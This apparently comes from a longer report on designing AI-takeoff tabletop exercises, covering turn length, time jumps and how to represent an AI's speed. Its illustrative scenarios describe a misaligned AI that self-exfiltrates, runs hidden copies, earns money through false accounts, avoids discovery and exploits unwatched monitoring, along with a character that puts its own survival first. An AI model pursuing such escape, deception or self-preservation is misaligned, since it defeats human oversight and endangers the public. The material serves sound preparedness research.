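Designers can make turn length reveal less about the pace of AI progress. They can round turns to a few standard lengths, such as three months, one month and one week, so that small changes in the multiplier do not show. They can also use short turns for wars and financial crises, so that a weekly turn does not always mean a takeoff. The facilitator can also announce the new date only after the teams have committed to their actions. This is realistic, since leaders do not know when the next crisis will come, but it makes planning harder because a team may order something that takes two months and then learn that only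 a week has passed.

Hiding the pace of AI progress entirely would also be unrealistic, because governments can see product releases, electricity use and which researchers have stopped publishing. An exercise could give each team its own estimate of the pace, with the company team's estimate being the most accurate.

### When the forecast becomes the clock

The most serious objection is that a variable clock builds the designer's forecast into the rules. If the designer doubles every multiplier, governments have half as many weeks before superintelligence, and nothing they decide during play can regain that time. Players may then conclude that governments are too slow, when the designer had already assumed this in setting the multipliers.

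Exercises with equal turns also contain a forecast of AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately made progress in Intelligence Rising faster than their own median estimates. With a formula for shortening turns, players can at least see the assumption as a number and dispute it. The larger problem is a forecast that stays fixed whatever the players do.

If the facilitator recalculates the research-speed multiplier every turn, turns can lengthen when players' actions slow research. In *AI 2027*, removing the human researchers in June would halve the pace of research, so turns should lengthen if a government dismisses them. In the "Optimal China" game, missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power, which should have slowed research sharply and given everyone more time. If turns had kept shortening after the strikes, the attackers would have lost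 much of what they had gained.

Turn length also depends on whose multiplier is used. In August 2027 of the scenario, the multiplier is 25 for the American project and 10 for the Chinese one. If each turn covers six months of progress at the leader's rate, it lasts about a week, and China makes about two and a half months of progress in that time. Using the leader's multiplier makes sense because the leader's systems cause most of the change. But the facilitator has to recalculate the turn length when the lead changes, and has to track each side's progress separately.

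Assumptions other than speed also matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played an early version of the exercise in November 2024 and wrote in *AI #92* (2024) that the outcome depended heavily on when certain abilities appeared, especially superhuman persuasion. Two exercises with the same multipliers could go very differently if persuasive AI advisers arrive in the second turn of one and the sixth of the other.

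### Which pace to assume

A designer can base the opening turns on evidence about the present. In July, METR (2026) reported two estimates by researchers of how much AI had raised their own productivity. One was about twofold, and the other, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, was about fourfold. METR urged great caution with both. Such estimates can easily be wrong because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

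Productivity also differs from the progress multiplier. If AI speeds up half of a research project and the other half is waiting for experiments, a fourfold gain in productivity makes the project 1.6 times faster, and a twofold gain makes it 1.3 times faster. Both figures are close to the 1.5 that *AI 2027* assumed for early 2026. Since then, AI systems have taken over more of the research at Anthropic, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, so an exercise that opens at the end of 2026 should probably start somewhat higher than 1.5.

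There is also good evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. In METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), newer models appeared to speed up software developers materially, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down.

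Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* puts its recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd favours this measure for judging whether a feedback loop has begun, because it concentrates on coding and AI research. He notes that many people expect the growth to speed up further, since a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months.

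A designer can't read the multiplier directly from these trends. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a new method like this can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. The post on time horizons also forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and that share can't keep growing as fast once it is large.

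Other critics question the later part of *AI 2027*. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He argues that wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws would interrupt the real course of events, and that such surprises can delay AI much more than they can speed it up. Writing in a personal capacity, he still expects events to go only slightly slower than in the scenario. He forecasts a "country of geniuses", a data centre full of AI systems at the level of the best experts, in August 2027, two months later than the scenario does.

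The complaint about smoothness is the more useful half of this critique for an exercise, because it suggests that the multiplier should sometimes fall. If a blockade of Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips, turns might lengthen from two weeks to six before shortening again. Players would also find it harder to predict the ending from the length of the turns.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Some months later, the group brought the date forward. An exercise that fixed its turn lengths to either model's forecast would soon have needed new ones.

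The highest multipliers are the most doubtful. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes what a 2,500-fold speedup would require. AI systems would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and run them with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. These gains multiply to 2,500, but any one of them would be a remarkable achievement. Designers should hesitate to base turn lengths on multipliers this large.

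*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 60% chance that an intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, about a 40% chance of three years in four months, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years in one year. If each turn covers six months of progress, three years of progress take six turns. Each turn lasts two months if the explosion takes a year, or about 20 days if it takes four months.

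*AI 2027* falls between these cases. Its multipliers imply roughly five years of overall progress in the nine months to the end of September, which makes it a reasonable fast case but not an obvious default. In a central case, turns might shrink from four months to about three weeks, with turns of a few days reserved for the fastest run.

### One scenario at several paces

Nobody knows the right pace, so a designer can run the same scenario at more than one. *AI 2027* says it is plausible that the developments of 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster. If each turn contains a fixed amount of progress, the number of turns depends only on the total progress in the scenario, so a slow takeoff takes no longer to play than a fast one.

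Suppose a takeoff takes nine months at the central pace and the group plays it in eight turns. The last column shows when the two-month security clearances would take effect if the government ordered them on the first day.

| Pace | Length of takeoff | Average turn | Clearances take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | under 2 months | about a week | just after the takeoff ends |
| Central | 9 months | about 5 weeks | in the first or second turn |
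| Five times slower | almost 4 years | 5 to 6 months | in the first turn |

Each run should use the same opening, roles and rules, and the organisers should compare the groups at equal levels of AI ability. Comparing them by date would match a government facing superintelligence with one whose companies have just automated their coding. If only the fast groups hand important decisions to AI advisers, lack of calendar time may be the cause, but it probably isn't if all the groups do so at about the same level of AI ability.

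In *AI 2040*, governments have deliberately slowed the technology, so using it as the slow version would not show how unprepared governments cope when progress is slow for technical reasons.

Three runs take 12 hours, and each needs different players, because people who have already seen the story will prepare for it. Differences between the runs can then also come from the players and the dice, so a single run at each pace is weak evidence. A quicker test replays one decision. The organisers give several groups the same briefing, set on the day a company reports its superhuman coder, and tell each group that the next turn will last four days, three weeks or five months. Each group then writes down its actions. This takes under an hour and shows which measures governments would drop when they have less time.

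## Skipping calm periods

Even when turns shorten as AI research speeds up, a group can spend half an hour on a period in which nobody has much to do. The facilitator can skip that period with a time jump, announcing a later date and describing what has changed before play resumes.

In a time jump, the facilitator or a script written beforehand determines everything that happens, whereas the teams' choices shape events in a turn of the same length, such as a two-year turn of Intelligence Rising. A jump takes only as long as the briefing that follows it, so skipping a decade can take no more session time than skipping a week.

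### Two ways to move a clock

A computer simulation of a queue, warehouse or battle can use one of two kinds of clock. An equal-step clock moves forward by the same small amount each time, and the program checks at every step whether anything has happened. A next-event clock jumps straight to the next event. The textbook chapter *Next-Event Simulation* defines an event as an occurrence that may change the state of the system. By that definition, the state doesn't change between events, so a program can skip the time between them without missing any changes.

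The chapter sets out the method in four steps, which a facilitator could adapt like this:

1. Write down the state of the world and a dated list of everything due to happen, such as elections, treaty deadlines and the ends of training runs.
2. Find the earliest item on the list, move the clock to its date and work out what it changes.
3. Add any new events that follow from it, with their dates, and cross out those it has made impossible.
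4. If the players would want to respond, stop and play a scene. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the story reaches its end.

Suppose a scene ends on 3 March. The list of upcoming events has a safety report due on 1 April, a training run that ends on 20 May, and an election in November. The facilitator moves to 1 April, notes that the report contains nothing new, and goes on to 20 May, when a company has a much better model and the players have something to discuss. The clock has covered 78 days in two moves instead of the 78 moves it would have needed with daily steps.

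An exercise differs from a computer program at the fourth step, because a program processes every event on its list, while a facilitator has to judge which events are worth the players' time.

Skipping ahead can be slower than moving in equal steps, even for a computer. *On Time Flow Mechanisms for Discrete System Simulation* compares three methods on a standard problem about a patrolling repairman, and the equal-step method generally ran fastest. The paper treats equal steps and skipping ahead as the ends of a continuum, with mixed methods between them. A facilitator could also use a mixed method, for example by playing monthly turns but skipping any month for which no team has submitted an order.

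The choice of clock can also change the results. *The effect of time-advance mechanism in modeling and simulation* (Alrowaie, 2011) compared the two clocks in models of queues, combat and human behaviour. Changing the clock or the step size could produce behaviour the modeller never intended and alter the recommendations drawn from the model. Alrowaie considered next-event clocks more trustworthy for informing decisions, because equal steps carry risks that modellers often cannot see.

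That advice only partly applies to exercises with human players. A program's event list contains everything that can happen in its simulated world, but a minister in an exercise might decide on an uneventful day to inspect a data centre, which the facilitator's list will not include. *Next-Event Simulation* notes in a footnote that programs that interact with a person in real time have to use equal steps. A tabletop exercise avoids that technical limit because the facilitator can stop the clock while people think, but jumping to the next event still takes away the players' chance to act before it.

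### RAND's Infinite Potential exercises

RAND builds its Infinite Potential exercises around two acute moments with a time jump between them. The format comes from a method called "The Day After...", which RAND used to study nuclear proliferation before adapting it to attacks on information systems. In the exercise behind RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a crisis between Iran and the United States. RAND ran the exercise six times, revising it along the way.

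The AI version takes two hours, and players don't need to prepare. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. The participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting.

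In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second turn takes place about a week later. By then, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, and the agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. In each turn, an expert briefs the players, who then debate what to recommend to the president.

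Each turn is a meeting that the players actually hold, so story time and real time pass at about the same speed within a turn. If each meeting lasts an hour and the second starts exactly a week after the first, the story covers 169 hours, of which 167 are skipped between the meetings. The compression ratio is about 85 for the whole session and about one during the discussions.

The skipped week contains much of the crisis. In all four runs, players tried to work out who was responsible for the attack, because the best responses to the possible culprits were incompatible. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. In the second turn, an expert told them who was responsible. Real officials would have spent the week with partial evidence, and might have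 had to decide on the third day whether to keep sending ships towards Taiwan when analysts were only 60% sure that China was innocent.

The players also miss the chance to contain the agents while they are spreading. A committee that recommended isolating suspect data centres on the first evening might have limited the damage, but in the scenario's second turn the agents are spreading worldwide regardless. A fixed script makes the groups easier to compare, since they all face the same second meeting. But all four groups had the same one-week jump, so the runs can't show whether a gap of a day or a month would have changed the recommendations.

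Another scenario in the series is about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

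The summary does not date the second turn, but the length of the jump matters a great deal. Players often favoured more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data for AI companies. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI. A month would be too short to staff an office for such checks, but six months might be enough to have one working by the time the company makes its announcement. Each skipped month would also use up a twelfth of China's schedule. Predd and colleagues report that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, so a facilitator who reuses the scenario should announce the date.

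A longer and less noticeable jump comes before play begins. RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology, world politics and known security weaknesses are much as they are today. This keeps the discussion on present weaknesses, but it also assumes that the government has made little use of a year's warning. In Robot Insurgency, the players wished for a response plan, backup systems for critical infrastructure, a private channel to China about rogue AI, and arrangements with companies for shutting down machines, all of which would have had to be in place before the attack.

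Participants expressed the same wish in a later scenario, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten sessions with 119 participants, whose highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. One attendee at a crisis exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events he had just faced.

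In some sessions, RAND has players revisit the skipped period by backcasting, which means working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent or soften it. Backcasting produces useful lists of measures, but players don't have to give anything up to add an item. A real government would have had to pay for backup systems when there was no emergency.

Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might already have fast attribution or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the original four could show how much such preparations help, but not whether a government would have chosen to make them.

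### A game with an active AI

In Robot Insurgency, no player controls the AI, so the script determines what it does during the jump. In *The Treacherous Turn*, a tabletop role-playing game, the players jointly control one misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it. Each player typically manages one of the AI's areas of expertise. A game master acts as the facilitator and plays all the humans.

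The introductory scenario on The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* page begins at a stage called "Confinement" and features a game-playing AI whose score depends on people's expressions of happiness. In the test version, the AI was in a nursing home and had to find a way onto the internet. The call for volunteers, *AI takeover tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn*, offered sessions of three to four hours with a follow-up a week later, so a group had much more playing time than one of RAND's committees.

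The Treacherous Turn has a "long mode" in which the AI's use of computing power matters most. The game's *Web Tool* page describes a compute tracker for this mode. It records the AI's compute points as players spend them, the computing tasks under way or finished, and the game time elapsed in turns. A separate log lists the plans the players have considered and marks those the AI has carried out.

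Players keep making decisions in long mode, so it is not strictly a time jump. It is useful to designers of other exercises because it gives the AI a budget and unfinished work during quiet periods. The human side has no such budget, at least in the tracker, and no player to spend it. An exercise about governments and AI could give both a budget.

### Six quiet months

Suppose an AI agent copies itself to an outside server in early March. The company finds the copy within a day and deletes it. In early September, agents of the same kind shut down part of the power grid. A facilitator who jumps from March to September skips six months with no obvious news, but a careful government would have spent those months training staff, and a misaligned AI would have spent them preparing the attack. If the facilitator announces the blackout without accounting for this work, the government still has the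 staff it had in March, while the AI has made all the preparations the script requires.

A preparation budget corrects some of this. Before the jump, each side gets six points to spend on projects, and the facilitator adds each completion date to the event list. The costs and times here are only illustrative:

| Side | Project | Cost in points | Time needed | Ready by September? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
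| Government | Train a monitoring team | 3 | 2 months | Yes |
| Government | Agree on emergency shutdowns with data-centre companies | 2 | 5 months | Yes |
| Government | Open a private channel to China | 1 | 3 months | Yes |
| Government | Install backup controls for the power grid | 4 | 9 months | No |
| AI | Set up three hidden copies | 3 | 2 months | Yes |
| AI | Earn money through false accounts | 2 | 4 months | Yes |
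| AI | Study the grid's control software | 3 | 5 months | Yes |

The government has enough points for the first three projects, or it can put four points into backup controls that will arrive three months too late for the blackout. It doesn't know when the blackout will happen, so choosing the backup controls may be sensible. The AI has enough points for its hidden copies and either money or knowledge of the grid. Giving each side six points is arbitrary, and the AI's share should depend on how much computing power it can use unnoticed. Separately, a designer can pause the game to give the AI player more time to think.

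These choices also affect whether the six months are calm. Suppose the AI's three copies run from the start of May to the end of August, and each has a 5% chance of discovery per month. Three copies over four months make 12 chances, so the probability that someone finds at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the government has trained its monitoring team and this doubles the monthly chance to 10%, the probability rises to about 72%. A facilitator who had already decided to jump to September would then probably skip a discovery.

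Standing orders are conditional orders that stay in force throughout a jump, so a team can act without stopping the jump. A government might write, "If a company reports a copy of its model on an outside server, disconnect the affected data centre within six hours and keep it offline for up to three days." The AI player might write that if anyone finds one copy, the others should do nothing for a month. Each order needs a condition that the team could observe. The government can't order a raid for the day a hidden copy starts running, because it won't know when that happens.

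Players will be tempted to write vague standing orders, such as "respond appropriately to anything serious", which leave the decision to the facilitator. Allowing only three orders, and requiring each to name a condition and a specific action, makes this harder. The "no-regret" measures that RAND's players identified would make good standing orders. Those players wanted to isolate data centres that might be compromised and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure regardless of who had launched the attack, so a team could order these steps without waiting for investigators to identify the attacker.

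No set of orders will cover everything, so the players also need to be able to interrupt the jump. The facilitator can go through the six months one at a time, reading out a public headline for each and handing every team a private note. Every team then returns a slip of paper, usually blank, so that handing one in doesn't reveal an interest in that month. If a team writes "stop", the clock stops and the group plays a short scene. For example, the government might stop the clock in June after a note about unexplained electricity use at a data centre, and send inspectors. If the AI player wants to stop for a secret reason, the facilitator can settle it by private note and leave the public clock running.

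One interrupt per team is probably enough. Without a limit, a nervous government would interrupt every month, turning the jump back into six monthly turns. With ten minutes for budgets, ten for standing orders, one for each of the six headlines and ten for a scene after one interrupt, the six months take 36 minutes, compared with three hours for six half-hour turns.

### Who decides what is calm

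The main objection to time jumps is that the facilitator decides what counts as calm, and usually knows how the scenario ends. The months from March to September may look empty to a facilitator whose next scripted event is a blackout, but a minister who had just learned of an escaped AI might see them as the last chance to act. Budgets and interrupts help only if the facilitator gives players a reason to use them. For example, if the private notes never mention electricity use, the government has no reason to stop the jump in June.

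The problem is worse when people lose control slowly, because there may be no obvious event to put on the list. Suppose AI systems make 10% of a ministry's decisions in January, and the share grows by four percentage points a month. Officials check the systems' work less closely each month because they rarely find mistakes, and the people who could do the work unaided gradually leave. By the following January the share is 58%. A facilitator who stops the clock only for sudden changes, such as a rise of ten points in a month, would skip the whole year. The players would then learn that they depended on the AI systems only around the time they tried to switch the systems off.

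Robot Insurgency has a similar gap. Its agents were already acting on their own when they attacked, so people had lost control of them before the first meeting. Players practise responding to the consequences, and only those who backcast discuss the period when someone might have noticed.

RAND starts with a crisis because Smith and colleagues think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, given how large the effects could be and how hard they are to predict. They expect policy to develop in response to crises and specific incidents. If they are right, an exercise that moves from one crisis to the next reflects how policy would actually develop, and the skipped months matter less because officials would have done little in them.

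Governments may in fact make policy only in emergencies, but skipping calm periods can still leave out important developments. AI systems can gain influence during months when officials are doing nothing, and that may be when they gain the most. The format also can't test whether governments would make policy without an emergency, because players who meet only in emergencies never get the chance.

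Calm periods may also become harder to find. RAND (2026) warned that damaging AI incidents could become persistent as companies and governments build AI agents into complex systems. At two incidents a month, the six quiet months would contain about twelve. A facilitator would have to skip most of them as routine, and one of those might be the first sign of a wider loss of control.

Designers can leave less to the facilitator's judgement, for example by stopping the clock when a quantity reaches a set level, however slowly it got there. With thresholds at 25% and 50% of the ministry's decisions, the clock would stop in May, when the share reaches 26%, and again in November, when it reaches 50%. This works only for quantities that the designer thought to track and that officials could plausibly measure. A ministry can't easily count the decisions in which a system has misled it, although it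 can count those it has delegated.

Another way is to stop on a few random dates and play ten minutes of an ordinary day, such as a meeting where an official has to approve a budget drafted by an AI system. Random stops also keep players from treating every pause as proof of a crisis. However, they are a weak safeguard against missing warning signs. If the signs are visible for only two months of the year, one random stop has a one-in-six chance of falling in that period, and three independent stops have about a 42% chance of at least one falling in it.

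The facilitator can also ask someone who doesn't know the ending to read the timeline before the session and mark where they would want to stop. If the facilitator planned to skip one of those dates, the group should probably play it. After the session, the players can do the same with a full log of the skipped months that includes what the AI was doing. If several of them would have stopped in June, the facilitator was wrong to treat June as calm.

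These checks make jumps reasonable for an exercise about responding to an emergency, where the months in between mainly determine what each side has ready. An exercise about whether officials would notice a slow loss of control should keep its jumps to a month or so, or use equal monthly turns. The players would then have to look at the ministry's figures twelve times in the year, and most times decide whether another four points was worth worrying about.

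## Giving the AI side more time to think

Shorter turns and time jumps move the clock for everyone at the table, so the person playing the AI still gets no more time than the person playing the president. A simple conversion shows how much the system in the story would have:

AI thinking time = scenario time × speed factor

A meeting that fills one working day gives a system with a speed factor of 50 the equivalent of 50 working days. If the ministers then go home for sixteen hours, the system gains another 100 working days before they return.

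Adler has described playing the AI in one of these exercises. About a dozen people sat around a conference table, with the players acting as the US president and his chief of staff directly across from him. He rolled dice to settle the AI's values and got a character that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. He then had to plan for it in half-hour rounds. If each round covered three months, a system with a speed factor of 50 would have had about twelve years to think in every round. Adler wrote that his plans were "probably all worse" than a real superintelligence's would have been.

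Giving the AI player more time in proportion is impossible. If the other teams get 30 minutes, the AI player would need 25 hours.

It is also easy to exaggerate the gap. At a speed factor of 50, a ten-second silence in a conversation gives the AI about eight minutes to think. People sometimes imagine it having weeks between two sentences, but even two weeks would require a factor of about 120,000. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a system run at about 50 times human thinking speed in September 2027. Together, they do almost five years of thinking during a ten-second silence, but each copy has only about eight minutes.

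### Four different advantages

Faster thought is one of several advantages an exercise might try to represent. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises three. A "speed superintelligence" does what a person can do, but faster. A "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts. A "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, though it isn't necessarily faster. A fourth advantage is that an AI with good enough robots might also act faster in the physical world.

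Suppose an AI wants a regulator to approve a data centre. Thinking faster would let it read all the regulator's past decisions before the meeting resumes. Running many copies would let it write to 500 officials at once. Better judgement would let it tell which official is ready to change her mind, and faster physical action would let it build the data centre sooner.

Extra table time represents faster thought most directly, because the player can think for longer before acting, as the AI would. It can also represent a few copies of the AI, since one player with an extra half hour can draft several letters that the copies would have written simultaneously. It adds little to judgement. A player who can't tell which official is ready to change her mind may be no better at it after another ten minutes. Extra time can't represent faster construction, because the facilitator decides when the data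 centre opens.

A designer therefore has to decide which advantages the AI has before choosing how to represent them. In a playtest of *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 people, three people played a faction called "The AI". Some playtesters were unsure whether the faction was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing powerful models.

### Pausing the game

Daniel Kokotajlo sketched a role-playing game in which the players are a misaligned AI, or a society of AIs on one server, and the game master plays everyone else. To represent the AI side's speed, the players may pause the game at any time, discuss what to do at length, and ask the game master about the background.

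This works best in a conversation that the group acts out in real time. Suppose the president asks the AI whether it has copied itself to an outside server. The AI player stops the clock, spends five minutes comparing possible answers, and then replies. If the system has a speed factor of 50, those five minutes correspond to a six-second silence in the scenario, so the player gets as much time to think as the system would. RAND's crisis meetings, which run in roughly real time, would suit this kind of pause.

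In a turn that covers weeks, a pause reproduces only a tiny part of the AI's advantage in thinking time. Ten extra minutes give the AI player 40 minutes against the other teams' 30, a ratio of 1.3 rather than 50. The modest benefit is that the AI player is less likely to overlook something obvious.

Kokotajlo's players are all on the same side, so nobody else has to wait. In an exercise with a dozen people, adding a ten-minute pause to each half-hour turn reduces a four-hour session from eight turns to six. The other players will also use the pause to think unless the organisers stop them. Asking them not to talk helps a little, but they can still think in silence.

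One arrangement that adds little time to the exercise is to let the AI team work while the facilitator resolves the other teams' actions. The AI team then commits last, after hearing what the others have ordered. This is reasonable when a fast system could observe a government's announcement and respond the same afternoon. Some orders are secret, however, so the facilitator should pass on only what the AI could have found out.

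A pause can also give away a secret. If the AI player stops the game just after a minister mentions power consumption, the minister will suspect that power consumption matters. Pausing at the same point in every turn avoids this, though it wastes time in turns when the AI player has nothing to work out.

### A speed statistic

Kokotajlo's design also tracks how fast the AI is running. A fast enough AI can do a year of research and design a 3D-printable gun in an instant of game time. The players only have to announce the project, and the game master tells them what it produced.

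An exercise with several sides could give the AI team a fixed amount of thinking time to divide among tasks. In an 18-day turn, a system with a speed factor of 50 has 900 days of thinking time, or about 30 months. The facilitator might decide that a thorough study of a company's security takes six months, a profile of each minister takes three and the design of a new training method takes twelve. The AI team then chooses tasks that fit in the time it has. The compute points in The Treacherous Turn have a similar purpose.

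At this speed, one copy would need a little over a week to do a year of research, so letting the AI side do it in an instant is too generous. The 300,000 copies in *AI 2027* could do it in about two seconds, but only if they could divide the work perfectly, and much research consists of steps that depend on earlier results. A budget can account for this by listing both the total work in each project and the shortest time in which copies could finish the steps that must be done in order.

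The facilitator also has to distinguish the speed factor from the progress multiplier. In March 2027 of the scenario, 200,000 copies of an AI do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to writing code. A facilitator who entered 30 as the multiplier would make the technology improve more than seven times too fast.

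Deciding what a year of research yields is difficult. The person playing the AI learns nothing from a simulated study of the company's security, so the facilitator has to supply the findings. Writing them before the session is safer, because a persuasive player can talk a facilitator who is improvising into nearly any discovery. For example, a card might describe a monitoring system that nobody checks at weekends, and the AI team would receive it only if they spent research time on the study. The drawback is that the AI can discover only what the designer thought of.

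### More actions

The AI side can also take several actions for each action by a government. This takes less table time than a long pause and lets the AI change course within a turn. Suppose the AI has three actions. It first asks a cloud company for more computing power, and the company refuses. It then approaches a second company through a false account. Finally, it uses what it learned from the refusal to make the new request look more ordinary.

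The AI team's three actions represent speed because each one uses the result of the one before. If the team had to write down all three at the start of the turn, the actions would instead represent three copies working in parallel.

Extra actions, like shorter turns, can give a side more chances to get lucky as well as more speed, because it rolls the dice more often. The extra rolls are appropriate when the attempts are independent, such as approaches to three companies. But if all three depend on whether one security team is competent, the facilitator should decide that once and apply the result to every attempt.

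Giving the AI side 50 actions for every one the other players take is unplayable, because at two minutes per action the facilitator would need 100 minutes to resolve a single AI turn. Even ordinary exercises strain the facilitator. One player who had tried both the AI Futures Project exercise and a shorter game wished that the response to creative strategies had depended less on how much time the facilitator had to make quick decisions. Giving the AI three actions instead of 50 makes it look slower than it is, but leaves time to resolve each action properly.

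Games about combat can represent speed in the rules instead. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) represented vehicles with AI by changing the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game. This suits a fight between vehicles, where a designer can specify how much better one side is at spotting or hitting the other, but it is much harder to write such statistics for a negotiation.

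Another option is to let machines act before people can intervene. In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players set how much autonomy their military systems had, partly to signal resolve. The speed of those systems led to escalation nobody had intended. A takeoff exercise could use the same method for cyber defence. If a government has authorised its AI to respond to attacks without approval, the facilitator resolves the whole exchange at once, and the president hears about it afterwards. This doesn't require any player to think faster, but it covers only decisions delegated in advance.

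### More people

A designer can give the AI side more time to think by adding people instead of minutes, since ten people thinking for half an hour provide five hours of thought. One suggestion is for an online audience to play the AI through a chat window. A crowd of 100 could contribute 50 hours of thought in a half-hour turn, twice the 25 hours that one player would need to match a speed factor of 50.

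The two totals are not equivalent, because a crowd represents many copies rather than one fast mind. It can look for weaknesses in 100 places at once, but nobody in it has thought about the problem for more than half an hour. Many people in the crowd will have the same idea. Someone also has to read the suggestions, and if that takes fifteen minutes, half the time has gone. A crowd on the internet can't keep secrets, and a player with a phone could read the chat.

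A team of three or four is easier to manage. One player can study the government's public statements, another can plan for the coming turn, and a third can argue against the others' proposals. But they need time to agree, while copies of one system may coordinate far better than strangers do. Kokotajlo's design also covers copies that can't communicate. The game master takes some of the players to another room, and each group has to guess what the others are doing.

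The size of the team also depends on how many AI factions the story has. In the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" game, AIs with different instructions often conflicted. One AI company's systems, which shared essentially the same instructions, started as 20% of all the AIs in the world and at one point made up a bit more than half. Five factions had roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. A designer could seat one player for each of those five, but the players would be rivals, so their combined thinking time shouldn't count as one AI's.

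### Plans made before the session

The AI player can do some of the thinking at home, which takes no time from the exercise. A player who gets the briefing a week early and has eight hours to prepare can arrive with a list of aims, a file on each of the other roles and a dozen conditional plans, such as what to do if the government orders a shutdown.

If the organisers determine the AI's values by dice, as in Adler's game, they should roll a week beforehand. Otherwise the player has to prepare for several different characters and will know none of them well.

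Preparation represents what the AI worked out before the story began, so it becomes less useful once the other players do something unexpected. A system with a speed factor of 50 could prepare again after every surprise, since it gets another eight hours of thought in just under ten minutes of scenario time. The player's file, however, becomes less relevant with each turn. The organisers can reduce this problem by pausing after three turns and continuing a week later.

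The other roles benefit from preparation too. After Sentient Futures' game, one participant said the animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared" and that proper work on strategy beforehand would have been essential. If the AI player gets a week and the others first open their briefings at the table, any advantage the AI player has may come mostly from having read the briefing. It is fairer to give everyone an evening with the public material and give only the AI player the rest of the week to prepare.

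### Language models as players and advisers

A language model works far faster than a person, so using one on the AI side can reproduce some of the AI's speed. The model can play the AI alone or advise the person playing it. Either arrangement is easy to set up in the games that *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues) calls open-ended, because players give their moves in ordinary language.

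*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of the first arrangement. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform and its naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. In each of five turns, the NATO players had 30 minutes to seek a majority for a joint response. If they failed, the alliance took no action that turn, though individual countries could still act.

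The institute had given the model weights for Russian priorities and institutions, and a penalty for escalation. A gamemaster checked its decisions only for obvious errors. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged video of the boarding and began covert underwater operations. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

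Some participants reported that the fast replies put them under constant pressure. This is the most relevant result for an exercise about a fast takeoff, although the model was playing a government. A real Russian government would have needed time to agree on those five measures, so the speed made the simulation less realistic. The same speed would be appropriate for an AI character. Wolfe gives the scenario's length both as about 24 hours in total and as about 24 hours per turn. With half an hour of discussion per turn, the compression ratio is about 10 in the first case and about 48 in the second. The quick replies are much easier to defend at the higher ratio.

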